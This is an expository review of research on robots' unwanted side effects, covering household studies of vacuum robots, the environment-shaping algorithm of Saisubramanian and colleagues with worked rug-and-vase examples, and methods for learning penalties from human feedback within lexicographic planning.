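Robot vacuum cleaners provide better evidence, because researchers have followed households that lived with them for months. For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and made 149 home visits over six months. They cite an earlier field study by Forlizzi and DiSalvo, in which people removed obstacles to help the robot.

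People started adapting their homes during the first run, when they followed the robot around, picking up wires and removing area rugs where necessary. Over the next few weeks, robots broke a full-sized mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture, and people took steps to stop it happening again. Before every run, they had to do things like fold rugs, clear clutter or block the robot's way with toy cars. They also made permanent changes, such as putting a book under a lamp so that the robot wouldn't get stuck climbing its base, and some cut the tassels off a rug.

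That is a more drastic change than a protective sheet, and it shows that people will sometimes alter things they own for a robot. But one man had said beforehand that he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear wires off the floor, and he stopped after a few trials because he had to pick up clutter each time. By the sixth month, those who carried on were folding rugs and putting wires away out of habit.

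Many households also changed where the robot worked. Before it arrived, everyone expected to run it throughout the home. One household marked all three floors on a plan, but six months later was using it only in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room. Restricting the robot to one room takes less effort than preparing a whole house, though the other rooms then need cleaning some other way.

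In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) repeated the exercise with nine households in Switzerland. After six months, three had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. The households made most of their adjustments to their homes in the first two weeks. One man spent about a week making his flat safe for the robot, and throughout the study he lifted the coffee table onto the sofa and moved the chairs before each run.

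Some of the changes were improvements in their own right. One family bought covers for cables that had long annoyed the mother. A 71-year-old woman moved a stack of magazines that had been in her living room for more than two years, and was glad of the space. These cases fit poorly with a strict reading of the premise Shah and colleagues proposed. A robot that found the magazines after two years might infer that she wanted them there, when she had just never found it urgent to tidy them up.

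The same woman would not let the robot near her Persian carpets, in case it marked them, and ran it only in the kitchen. Other objections had more to do with appearance than effort. Several people didn't want the charging station in the living room, where they received guests, and one mother complained that it looked too much like work. A protective sheet on a wall might well meet the same objection, however little it costs. Households also reacted differently to the same physical feature. In two homes, door sills kept the robot from leaving a room. One household found this made the robot less useful, while a woman in the other liked being able to keep it in the kitchen.

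Fink and colleagues conclude that households generally disliked adjusting their homes for the robot. People living alone found it easier, since moving a carpet in a shared home required everyone's agreement. This general dislike is compatible with the survey in which 74% said they would put up a sheet, because the survey described a single change, whereas a working robot repeatedly needed help with wires, rugs and chairs.

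Both field studies probably overstate people's willingness. The participants volunteered to live with a robot and received it free, and in the Atlanta study about half the households earned more than $100,000 a year. Many of their changes were also meant to keep the robot from getting stuck, which is a task failure, not a side effect. People may work harder to get a clean floor than to prevent a scuffed wall. Newer research still treats the home's layout as important. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and Skov studied 24 people in private households and made automation and the physical environment one of their three main themes.

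### Warehouses and roads

Companies can accept much larger changes than households. Amazon improved its robots' performance by rearranging its warehouses, covering skylights to reduce glare, and repositioning air-conditioning units to blow out to the side, according to Saisubramanian and Zilberstein. A company that owns both the building and the robots benefits directly from such changes and can spread their cost over many runs. It also has less reason to worry about whether a covered skylight spoils the room, since employees may care but usually can't veto the change.

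Roads are a harder case because the authority that pays for a change often doesn't own the vehicles that benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite traffic signs with barcodes and redesigned roads, which other researchers have recommended to make self-driving cars more reliable. Recommendations are weaker evidence of what people will accept than rebuilt roads already in use. The warehouse and road examples also concern how well the machines do their jobs. They show that organisations will reshape places for machines when it pays, but not that they would do so to prevent side effects such as splashing a pedestrian.

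### Sizing a list

The field studies suggest letting the robot run under supervision before writing the list. People learned what needed changing by watching the robot, and few would have thought of the lamp in advance. The designer can then write down each kind of damage with one or two remedies. Remedies should differ in what they require of people, since near-duplicates add little. In the box-pushing simulations, testing only three modifications worked about as well as testing all 24.

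Keeping the robot out of a room belongs on most household lists, because people resorted to it when they didn't want to change the room. It needs no new equipment if the room has a door. But the robot can't do any work in that room, so this option suits a spare room with an heirloom carpet better than a hallway the robot has to cross.

Everyone who shares the space should see the list before the search begins. An entry that someone will refuse is worse than a missing one, because the designer may select it. Each part of a bundle should also stay on the list as a separate entry, in case someone refuses another part. In the illustrated room, the designer would choose to cover the rug and move the vase together. If a flatmate then refuses to have the vase moved, the household can fall back on covering the rug alone.

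Estimates of the effort involved should separate changes that people make once from those they repeat. Putting a book under a lamp takes a minute. Folding the rugs might take only two minutes, but doing it every day for six months takes about six hours.

If a robot could cause three kinds of damage in a room, listing two remedies for each gives six entries. The best combination of remedies, a way to keep the robot out, and the option of changing nothing bring the total to nine. This is only a rough guide, but if a home needs dozens of entries, the robot is probably unsuitable for it. A longer list is reasonable for a warehouse operator, or for anyone whose changes alter the robot's route and so need testing in combination.

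Two weeks is a sensible time for a first review, since most of the adjustments in the Swiss homes had happened by then. A second review after about two months would show which chores people have stopped doing. If nobody folds the rug any more, the household should raise the listed cost of folding it or replace that entry with something permanent.

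## Choosing a modification and checking its effects

Once a household has agreed on a list of permitted changes, the designer has to find out which one to use. The designer can't tell from the list alone, because the agent may take a new route after a change and damage something else. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore have the designer and the agent take turns. The designer changes the room, the agent plans again, and the designer checks what the new plan would damage.

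### The shaping algorithm

The designer starts with the original room $E_0$, the list of modifications, and a budget, which is the number of modifications they are willing to test. They keep track of the current room $E$ and the best room found so far, $E^*$. At first, both are $E_0$, and the lowest recorded penalty is infinite.

1. The agent plans for the original room and gives the designer some sample runs from start to goal.
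2. If the list is longer than the budget, the designer prunes it.
3. The designer notes which action the agent took in each state, treats the result as the agent's policy, and estimates the side-effect penalty in the current room. If this is the lowest penalty so far, the current room becomes the best room.
4. If the penalty is within the tolerance, the search stops.
5. Otherwise, the designer works out the utility of each remaining entry, assuming that the agent keeps to its policy, and picks the highest. If the best option is to change nothing, the search stops.
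6. The designer crosses the chosen entry off the list and applies it to the original room, and the agent plans again. If the agent can finish its task within the slack, it returns new sample runs and the changed room becomes the current room. If not, it returns no runs and the current room stays as it was. The designer goes back to step 3.

The search also stops when the designer has tested every modification. In practice this looks the same as stopping at step 5, because "change nothing" always stays on the list and is eventually the only entry left.

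Step 5 takes little compute because it reuses the old policy, while step 6 needs a new plan, so the designer scores every entry but tests only the most promising ones. The designer can do all of this on a shared map, so nobody has to move furniture until the search is over. Step 3 compares only penalties, so the cost of a modification affects only what the designer tries next.

### The rug and the vase as separate entries

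The illustrated room shows a weakness in this procedure. (The trace is a worked example that appears in neither paper.) The robot dirties three cells of rug and breaks a vase, for a total penalty of 20. The options on the list are to cover the rug with a sheet (cost 2), move the vase (cost 1), or change nothing. The tolerance is zero, and none of these options affects the robot's route.

| Round | Current room | Penalty | Best room so far | Next choice | Utility of that choice |
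|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 20 | Original (20) | Lay the sheet | 13 |
| 2 | Rug covered | 5 | Rug covered (5) | Move the vase | 4 |
| 3 | Vase moved, rug bare | 15 | Rug covered (5) | Change nothing | 0 |

In round 2, the utility formula scores each entry against the current room, which already has the sheet in it, but step 6 applies every modification to the original room, where the rug is bare. Moving the vase would remove the current room's remaining penalty of 5 at a cost of 1, so its utility is 4. The designer expects a penalty of 0 and gets 15, although the robot has followed the same route throughout. If they had scored the room they were about to test, the utility would have been 5 − 15 − 1 = −11, and they would have stopped with the sheet in place.

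The result depends on which version of the algorithm the designer uses. The 2022 listing by Saisubramanian and colleagues returns $E^*$, the best room found, which has the sheet and a penalty of 5. The 2021 listing by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein returns $E$, the last room in which the agent could complete its task, which here has the bare rug and a penalty of 15. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying proof refers to $E^*$, but a program that follows the listing as printed will return the wrong room.

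The designer can get both remedies without listing them as a bundle by running the search again, with the room with the covered rug as the new original room. Moving the vase then has a utility of 4 and leaves no penalty. If later searches include changes that slow the robot down, the designer should still measure the slack from the room as it was before any changes. Otherwise, two searches with a slack of 6 each could turn a 20-unit delivery into a 32-unit one.

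### Pruning similar modifications

To prune near-identical entries, the designer compares the maps that two modifications would produce. If the maps are close enough, the designer deletes the more expensive modification, and continues until the number left matches the budget. In their simulations, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein measure closeness by the Jaccard distance,

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

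which is the share of all the items on either map that appear on only one of them.

This works when similar maps lead to similar damage, but a small difference between maps can mean a large difference in damage. Suppose the vase is already safe and the map of the room lists 20 items. The designer could cover two of the three rug cells that the robot crosses, at a cost of 0.4, or all three, at a cost of 0.6. The first map then has 22 items and the second has those 22 plus one more, so the distance between them is 1/23, or about 0.04. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the designer deletes the longer strip, which costs more. The shorter strip leaves one dirty cell and a penalty of 5. Deleting the longer strip saves one test and 0.2 units of sheeting, but it removes the only entry that works for a designer with zero tolerance.

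The option of changing nothing can make this worse, because it has zero cost and so wins any comparison with an entry that has a cost. If the threshold is loose, a modification that barely alters the map, such as moving a vase by one cell, can be discarded in favor of the unchanged room before anyone has worked out which side effects it would prevent.

A better rule might be to keep the more useful of two similar entries instead of the cheaper one. The designer could first estimate the utilities from the sample runs they already have, although the estimates would be unreliable for changes that alter the route. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also tried clustering the modifications, which worked about as well as the pairwise method but took longer. They expect clustering to be more useful for much larger lists. If no entry left after pruning meets the tolerance, a deleted one still might, so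 the designer should test the deleted entries too.

### Admissible, proper and robust shaping

Saisubramanian and colleagues define three standards for a changed room:

- Shaping is **admissible** if the agent can still finish its task within the slack and the penalty is no higher than in the original room. Moving only the vase is admissible, since the robot's route is unchanged and the penalty falls from 20 to 15.
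- Shaping is **proper** if it is admissible and also brings the penalty within the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, moving the rug and the vase to corners that the robot doesn't visit is proper.
- Shaping is **robust** if every policy that respects the slack keeps the penalty within the tolerance, whether or not the agent currently follows it. Covering the whole rug and locking the vase in a cabinet is robust, because no route could damage either of them.

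A rug in an unused corner is safe only while the robot's route avoids that corner, whereas a covered rug stays clean on any route.

The algorithm guarantees admissible shaping because it records the original room first and replaces it only with a room that has a lower penalty and a plan within the slack. The 2021 proof assumes that the designer knows the agent's exact policy and tests the whole list, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the designer's estimates are. The algorithm can't guarantee proper shaping, because the list may contain nothing that brings the penalty within the tolerance, or the only entry that does may have drawbacks that outweigh the damage it prevents.

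A change can meet the definition of robust shaping trivially. A wall across the middle of the room, for example, would leave the robot with no policy that respects the slack, so every such policy would count as harmless because there are none. A designer should therefore also check that a supposedly robust change is admissible.

Checking robustness properly requires finding the most harmful policy that stays within the slack. If the penalty adds up step by step, a linear program like the one for locked features could find this policy by maximising the penalty while limiting the loss on the task. But neither the agent nor the designer could set up the program alone, because the agent doesn't know the penalties and the designer doesn't know the agent's model. It is easier to choose modifications that make the damage physically impossible.

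### Why some changes leave the agent's plan alone

Saisubramanian and colleagues call a modification policy-preserving if it leaves the agent's policy unchanged, as covering the rug with a sheet does. They prove that a modification is policy-preserving if it changes only features that the agent's policy doesn't depend on.

The agent works out its policy from the features in its model, the available actions, their likely results and their rewards. If a modification changes none of these, the agent faces the same problem as before. It must therefore arrive at the same policy, provided that it always finds an optimal one and always settles ties in the same way.

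A policy-preserving modification needs no slack, and the designer's prediction that the agent will keep to its route is correct. If several agents share the same model, the result holds for all of them. Such a modification is also robust if it rules out every combination of features whose penalty exceeds the tolerance. (The 2021 paper left out the reference to excessive penalties. Read literally, its condition rules out every combination of features, which no room could satisfy.)

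The designer can't always tell in advance whether a modification is policy-preserving, because that depends on the agent's model. A robot that estimates how slippery the floor is might steer around the sheet. The designer can check by having the agent plan again and comparing the new sample runs with the old ones.

The proof also covers only the plan, which can turn out differently in the changed room. If the sheet wrinkles under the box, the robot may get stuck on a route that is still the fastest according to its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the model includes everything relevant to the task, but the sheet may add something relevant that wasn't there before. A trial delivery over the real sheet would quickly show whether the robot gets stuck.

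### Blocking off the rug

A barrier around the rug and the vase is different because it blocks the robot's old route. The barrier's utility of 19.2 in the illustrated room includes only the damage it would prevent, not the effects of what the robot would do next. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the exchange between designer and agent as a game with incomplete information, in which the designer learns how the agent responds to a change only after the agent has planned again.

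The detour adds 6 units of time, so the robot accepts the barrier only if its slack is at least 6. If it accepts and the new route crosses five cells of a second rug, the barrier raises the penalty to 25, when the designer expected 0. The 2022 algorithm then goes back to the original room, because 25 is higher than the 20 on record. If the barrier is the only modification on the list, the 2021 listing as printed returns the room with the barrier, which isn't admissible.

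A smaller transfer of harm can pass the test. If the detour crosses only two cells of the second rug, the penalty falls from 20 to 10 and the algorithm records an improvement, even though the second rug may belong to someone whose rug was clean before. If the designer doesn't know that the second rug stains easily, they will count no penalty for crossing it.

### Checks before keeping a modification

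A modification that passes the algorithm can still fail in use, usually because one of the algorithm's assumptions doesn't hold in the actual room. Some of these failures are easy to detect if the designer knows what to check.

#### Too few sample runs

The designer can only count damage that they know about. The simulated robot slips to the right on one move in ten, so if a vase stands just to the right of one square on the route, the robot breaks it in about one run in ten. A designer who watches two runs will miss this 81% of the time, and needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the vase breaks only when the robot slips twice in a row, the chance per run is 1% and the designer needs 299 runs.

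In the box-pushing simulations with avoidable side effects, a designer searching the whole list tested one modification after seeing two runs and six after seeing 50, most likely because the extra runs revealed damage the designer had missed. A penalty estimate that keeps rising as runs are added is a sign that the sample is still too small. Another sign is the robot reaching a state that appeared in none of the runs, because the designer then doesn't know what it will do there.

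Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that the variety of the runs matters as well as their number. The designer could ask for a few extra runs that start from squares next to fragile objects, to see how the robot behaves after a slip without waiting for one to happen.

#### Ties and approximate plans

A robot crossing an open floor often has many equally good routes. A robot that never slips and has to go four squares east and four squares north has 70 shortest routes. The proof about policy-preserving changes assumes that the robot has a fixed way of choosing among equally good routes. A robot that chooses at random might cross the rug in the sample runs, then pass the vase after someone has covered the rug with a sheet, even though its model can't represent the sheet.

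The designer can test for ties between routes by having the agent plan several times without changing anything between runs. If the routes differ, ties are probably the cause. The manufacturer could fix the rule for settling them. Otherwise the designer needs a change that makes all the tied routes safe, which robust shaping would do.

Different routes can also come from a planner that finds only approximately optimal policies. In that case, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein acknowledge, the slack guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the fastest delivery takes 20 units but the planner finds one that takes 24. With a barrier added, it finds a route that takes 26. The measured loss is 2, so the barrier is accepted when the slack is 3, although the true loss is 6. Conversely, a poor plan for the changed room can make a good modification look too slow.

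A barrier only removes routes, so it can't shorten the best possible delivery time. If adding one shortens the planned delivery time, the earlier plan wasn't optimal, and the designer should give the planner more time and measure the slack again.

#### Later tasks

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that one set of changes may not suit every task, and they weight each task by how likely it is. The same approach works for side effects. Suppose a robot spends 80% of its runs delivering boxes and 20% vacuuming. A sheet prevents a penalty of 15 on each delivery but jams the vacuum, which its owner rates as a penalty of 40. The average benefit is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = 4 per run, which justifies a sheet that costs 2. If vacuuming rises to 30% of runs, the average becomes 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 40 = −1.5, so the sheet does more harm than good.

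*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an agent's plan can harm whoever uses the space next. A plan has a goal side effect if it makes another agent's goal impossible to reach, and a policy side effect if it stops that agent's existing way of reaching the goal from working. A designer could apply the same tests to modifications. If a barrier cuts off the window, so that nobody can water the plants there, it has a goal side effect. If it blocks people's usual route but they can still reach the window by another path, it has only a policy side effect.

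Counting an agent's changes to its environment is a poor substitute for checking whether others can still reach their goals. In one example, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. Ordinary planning produced 17 unrequested changes and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Planning for the fewest changes reduced the changes to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Planning to protect the goals left only one blocked, though it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

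(The terminology can be confusing here. Klassen and colleagues call a plan policy-preserving when it disrupts *other* agents' policies as little as possible. A barrier across a doorway that the robot never uses preserves the robot's policy, but it could disrupt the routes of everyone else in the house.)

A yes-or-no test of whether a goal is still achievable can overlook serious inconvenience. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* instead gives each future goal a value of $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps needed to reach it and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching a window five steps away has a value of 0.59. If a barrier makes the walk 30 steps long, the value falls to 0.04. These values are for the agent's own future tasks, so a designer would need to repeat the calculation for each person, because people's abilities differ. Klassen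 and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. Someone who moves a vase out of the robot's way could likewise put it beyond other people's reach.

#### Other agents and people in the room

Several robots can cause damage together that none of them causes alone. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that each carry a large shelf. One robot in a narrow corridor is harmless, but several at once block the way for people. A designer who tests a modification with one robot at a time would miss this problem. A barrier could also create it by sending every robot down the same corridor.

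Their system estimates the penalty for all the robots' policies together. To divide the blame, it calculates how much of the penalty each robot could have avoided, for example by carrying a smaller load. Apart from a tiny constant, each robot's raw score is the average of that amount and the largest possible penalty. The system then scales the scores so that they add up to the actual penalty.

Suppose two robots with large shelves and one with a small box are in the corridor. The penalty is 10, the maximum, and removing either large shelf would eliminate it. The robots with shelves score 10 each. The robot with the box can't reduce the penalty, so it scores 5. After scaling, the blame is 4, 4 and 2. The robot with the box still gets a fifth of the blame for a blockage it didn't cause, so a designer should look at what each robot could have avoided before deciding where to make a change.

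Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that a modification doesn't create new coordination problems among agents, and say that any such problem would show up as a breach of the slack. But if each robot plans as though it were alone, the delays they cause each other appear only when they all run at once. The final check should therefore include every robot that normally shares the space.

Comparing the room before and after a task also misses harm that happens in between. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent keeps a tool for its whole shift, even after it has finished using it, so others have to wait. If the agent returns the tool at the end, the final state looks fine. In a house, a detour could leave the robot standing in the kitchen doorway every morning at breakfast. Asking the people who live there would reveal this problem long before any penalty estimate did.

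A change that protects one person can also inconvenience another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that shares a path to an exit with Alice and Bob. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice a weight of 1 walks around the flowers. With a weight of 10, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which protects the flowers but forces Bob to take a longer route. If Bob would otherwise have trampled the flowers, the fence prevents a loss that the agent counts as 200, so Bob's few extra steps hardly affect its decision.

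One of their scoring rules compares each party's prospects with those at the start and counts only losses. If a barrier improves Alice's prospects by 15 and worsens Bob's by 4, an ordinary sum gives +11, while this rule gives −4. The barrier may still be a good idea, but a negative score is a reason for the designer to talk to Bob before putting it up.

#### Changes that are hard to undo

The algorithm tests each modification starting from the original room. The designer can restore that room instantly on a map, but some changes to a real house can't be undone. If someone cuts the tassels off a rug, the next modification on the list will be tested in a different room from the first. Temporary versions avoid this problem. For example, a loose sheet can show whether a fitted cover would work, and a row of heavy boxes can stand in for a wall.

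Some harm also takes time to appear. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind then knocks over a vase. If the agent compares its next action only with doing nothing from that moment, it has no reason to shut the door, because the vase would now break anyway. It does have a reason if it compares the outcome with what would have happened had it never opened the door. A designer who props a door open for a robot can make the same mistake by comparing today's room with yesterday's, rather than with the room as it would be if nobody had propped the door open.

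A permanent change can also still be in place after the agent it was made for has been updated. If a software update adds floor coverings to the robot's model, a sheet that didn't affect its route before might now make it go past the vase. The designer should therefore ask for new sample runs after an update, even if nothing in the room has moved.

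## When to change the environment and when to correct the agent

Instead of protecting the rug, its owner could teach the robot to keep off it. The robot would then change its plan, and the room could stay as it is. Saisubramanian and colleagues developed this approach alongside environment shaping and tested both in simulation. Their results show fairly clearly when teaching fails, but they are much weaker evidence about which approach is better when both could work, because the setup of the direct comparison favoured shaping.

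### Learning a penalty from people

The robot starts with no information about side effects. It collects feedback on its actions, trains a model that predicts the side-effect penalty of each action in each state, and plans again, with the second goal of minimizing that penalty. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It lets the robot apply feedback about one square of rug to squares that have received no feedback.

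Saisubramanian and colleagues compare four kinds of human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot concludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | States the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | The penalty itself | People can rarely put an exact number on harm |
| Approval | Approves or rejects randomly chosen actions | Rejected actions have a fixed penalty | Strict approval hides differences in severity, and lenient approval ignores mild harm |
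| Corrections | Watches a run and replaces each unacceptable action | Every other action in that state is harmful | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Does the whole task acceptably a few times | Its own plan is harmful wherever it differs | The robot learns nothing about places the person didn't visit |

Corrections and demonstrations can also teach the robot things that are false. Suppose the robot heads for the rug and its owner tells it to turn left. Turning right might have been just as good, but the robot now treats it as harmful. If the owner demonstrates a route along the left wall out of habit, the robot concludes that its own route along the right wall does damage.

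The robot could also learn by trying random actions and receiving a penalty when one causes harm. This would be dangerous with a real car, so the experiments use a simulator, but somebody still has to program the penalties into it.

### Ranking the task above the side effects

The robot now has two goals, fast delivery and little damage, which may have different units. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank them with a lexicographic MDP, which has several reward functions in strict order of priority. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

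The planner solves for the task first. In each state, it keeps only the actions that are close enough to the best one for the task, and it then minimises the side-effect penalty using only those. Let $A_i(s)$ be the actions available to goal $i$ in state $s$, and let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected reward for goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues as well as possible. The next goal may use only the actions in

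$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{ a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i \Big\},$$

where $\eta_i$ is the largest loss allowed at that step.

For example, a robot in front of the rug might have three options. Going straight on takes 20 units of time and has a side-effect penalty of 15. Cutting across a corner of the rug takes 21 units and has a penalty of 5, and going round takes 26 units and has no penalty. With an allowance of $\eta = 0$, the robot goes straight on, and it would dirty the rug even to save a thousandth of a unit of time. With $\eta = 1$ it cuts the corner, and with $\eta = 6$ it goes round.

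Users set the slack $\delta$ for the whole task, so the planner has to convert it into a limit for each step. The formula is $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that loses at most $\eta$ at every step loses at most

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} = \delta$$

in total, so it can't exceed the slack.

This guarantee makes the agent very cautious. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.95$, so the limit for each step is a twentieth of the slack. The robot's owner would have to allow a slack of 120 to let it lose 6 units in a single decision, even if it faces that decision only once. A simulated car that loses one unit by slowing down for a puddle would need a slack of 20. The cars in the experiments reduced splashing with a slack of only a few units, so either they had clean routes that were almost as fast, or the planner applied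 the limit less strictly than the formula requires.

Slack is also a problem for other lexicographic methods. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a method by Skalse and colleagues requires very small slack values, which effectively keeps the ranking strict. The planner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also works through its goals in order and allows only a small tolerance at each stage.

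Some recent work puts avoiding harm ahead of reward. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) estimates its future reward and its future norm violations separately. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses among them by reward. If it instead traded violations off against reward, and rewards had no upper limit, a large enough reward could justify any violation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic goals, which are ranked in strict order of priority, from axioms about preferences, and illustrates them with an agent that gives up a high reward for more safety. Strict priority suits serious harms better than minor ones such as a dirty rug.

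### Estimating the slack

A user may not know how much slack the agent needs to avoid side effects. Once the agent knows which actions cause them, it can calculate the slack by disabling all of those actions, solving its model again and measuring how much the task's value drops.

Suppose a robot can deliver a box over the rug in 8 units of time, behind the sofa in 11, or through the hallway in 14. The route behind the sofa knocks over a vase. If the robot knows only about the rug, it disables the pushes onto the rug, finds the 11-unit route and returns a slack of 3. If it also knows about the vase, it has to use the hallway, and the slack is 6. If the hallway door is also shut, no clean route remains and the slack is infinite.

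Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the smallest sufficient slack when the side effects are known and avoidable and the agent solves both models exactly. With learned penalties, it can underestimate or overestimate the slack needed. A robot that hasn't learned about the vase calculates that a slack of 3 is enough, then breaks the vase. A robot that has wrongly learned to avoid the hallway concludes that it can't do the task without side effects.

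The procedure is also limited to solutions that avoid side effects completely. In one of Saisubramanian and colleagues' examples, a slack of 50% of the task's optimal value removes every side effect, while a slack of 25% leaves a penalty of only three. Many users would prefer the smaller slack, but the procedure does not offer it. The researchers suggest presenting solutions for several slack values and letting the user choose.

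### What feedback achieved

The feedback experiments used a box-pushing task and a driving task, each with five layouts of 15 by 15 squares. The penalty for pushing the box was 10 on one type of surface, 5 on a second, and zero on a third. The car took one unit of time per square at high speed and two at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle had a penalty of 5, or 10 with a pedestrian nearby. The agents' states included the surface type in box-pushing and the presence of puddles and pedestrians in driving, so they could represent the harm.

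When the agent could avoid the side effects, corrections needed the fewest queries. Random queries and strict approval substantially reduced harm with 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it didn't flag mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help. They included too few examples of harmful actions, and some demonstrated actions would have exceeded the agent's slack.

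Five hundred queries at five seconds each would take about 42 minutes. That is a long time to spend protecting a rug, since the robot only had to learn which of three surfaces to keep the box off, and its owner could have told it that in one sentence.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested an agent that subtracted a weighted penalty from its reward, as relative reachability does. It did poorly at every budget when it used penalties learned from random queries. With the true penalties, it sometimes did about as well as an agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects. So the weighted sum seems to have been more sensitive to errors in the learned penalties than the ranking was.

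Agents that learned by exploring took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The rate made little difference, probably because the agents all stayed fairly close to their usual routes, where most of the relevant harm was. In another test, the agents received between 40% and 100% of the estimated slack. More slack tended to reduce the side-effect penalty and had only a small effect on the time taken.

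#### When no clean route exists

In some box-pushing layouts, the robot couldn't reach the goal without crossing a surface that the box would damage. The slack procedure returns infinity in such cases, so the experimenters set the slack to 15% of the expected cost of the task. Most kinds of feedback still helped the robot choose less harmful routes, but strict approval did worse than before.

Suppose, for example, that one route crosses three squares with a penalty of 10 each, and another crosses four squares with a penalty of 5 each. The second route is less harmful, with a total penalty of 20 compared with 30. But under strict approval the person rejects every action on both routes, and the robot gives each a penalty of 10. It calculates 30 for the first route and 40 for the second, so it chooses the first, which is more harmful.

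Even perfect feedback can only reduce harm of this kind, not remove it.

#### When the agent can't represent the harm

In another test, the experimenters removed the features the agents needed, so the box robot could base its predictions only on whether it was pushing the box, and the car only on its speed. Both had trouble avoiding side effects because the feedback now seemed contradictory. For example, the robot couldn't tell squares where pushing the box was harmless from squares where it was harmful.

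Suppose a tenth of the pushes in the feedback were over a rug and had a penalty of 10 each, while the rest had none. The robot would learn that every push has an average penalty of 1. It would then predict a penalty of 20 for a direct route across the rug with 20 pushes, and 26 for a detour with 26 pushes, so it would wrongly rate the direct route as less harmful. More feedback would only make the average more precise. A car in the same position would learn that speed is slightly bad everywhere, and might use up its slack by driving slowly on dry roads.

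Some harm also depends on a whole sequence of actions. For example, a rug might show wear only after ten crossings. The feedback method assigns a penalty to each action separately, so it can't handle this kind of harm. A designer who changes the environment can judge whole runs instead.

### What shaping achieved

In the box-pushing experiments with shaping, the robot's state left out the rug and the vase, the designer had the list of 24 modifications, and both the slack and the tolerance were zero. After watching at most five runs, the designer could find a modification that prevented the side effects without changing the robot's route.

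When the side effects were avoidable, the number of modifications tested depended on how many runs the designer had watched:

| Runs watched | Tests with the whole list | Tests with a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 or 100 | 6 | 3 |

Except after two runs, the budget halved the number of tests, and the designer prevented about as much harm as with the full search. This avoided only a few tests, because even the full search tested at most six of the 24 entries.

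The driving problem was harder. The map had 25 by 15 squares, and the car's state contained only its location. The penalty for driving fast through a pothole was 2 if it was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The list had 12 changes, which lowered speed limits or filled potholes, either in particular zones or everywhere. With a slack of 25% and a tolerance of zero, a designer who could test the whole list removed all the side effects after watching ten runs. A designer with a budget of 4 reduced them but never removed them all.

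The pruning rule may explain the remaining harm. It favours cheaper entries, and filling every pothole is the most expensive entry, though also the most certain to remove all the harm. If pruning deleted that entry, watching more runs wouldn't have restored it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack and the tolerance in the driving task from 0% to 25%. With a tolerance of at least 15%, a slack of 15% reduced the harm considerably. With a slack of 25%, the car avoided side effects at every tolerance they tried. The cost of the trip depended mostly on the slack. Lower speed limits slow cars down, whereas the box-pushing robot needed no slack because its designer could protect objects without lengthening its route.

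In 2021, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran the driving task with 10 to 300 cars. With 300 cars, the search took 752 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per car. Filling one pothole helps every car that passes, including cars that can't learn. Feedback, by contrast, has to reach each car's model, although identical cars could share what one has learned.

### How fair the comparison was

The shaping experiments also included an agent that learned from feedback. A person approved or rejected each action during the agent's usual run. The agent then disabled the rejected actions and planned again. If the new plan exceeded the slack, the agent ignored the feedback and kept its old plan. With a budget of 500, it failed to prevent the side effects in either task.

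Feedback had little chance of working because neither agent's state described what was being damaged, so neither could apply the feedback reliably to new places. In box-pushing, the slack was also zero, so the robot discarded any plan that took even one unit longer than the original. Feedback had worked much better in the earlier experiments, where the agents had both the right features and some slack. The comparison shows that shaping can work where feedback can't, but not that shaping is better when both are possible.

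The setup favoured shaping in other ways too. The experimenters wrote the list, set the penalties and treated the modifications as taking little effort. The simulated designer could change the room without physical work. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that research on side effects relies on toy domains, and they started a public collection of real incidents to help researchers move beyond them.

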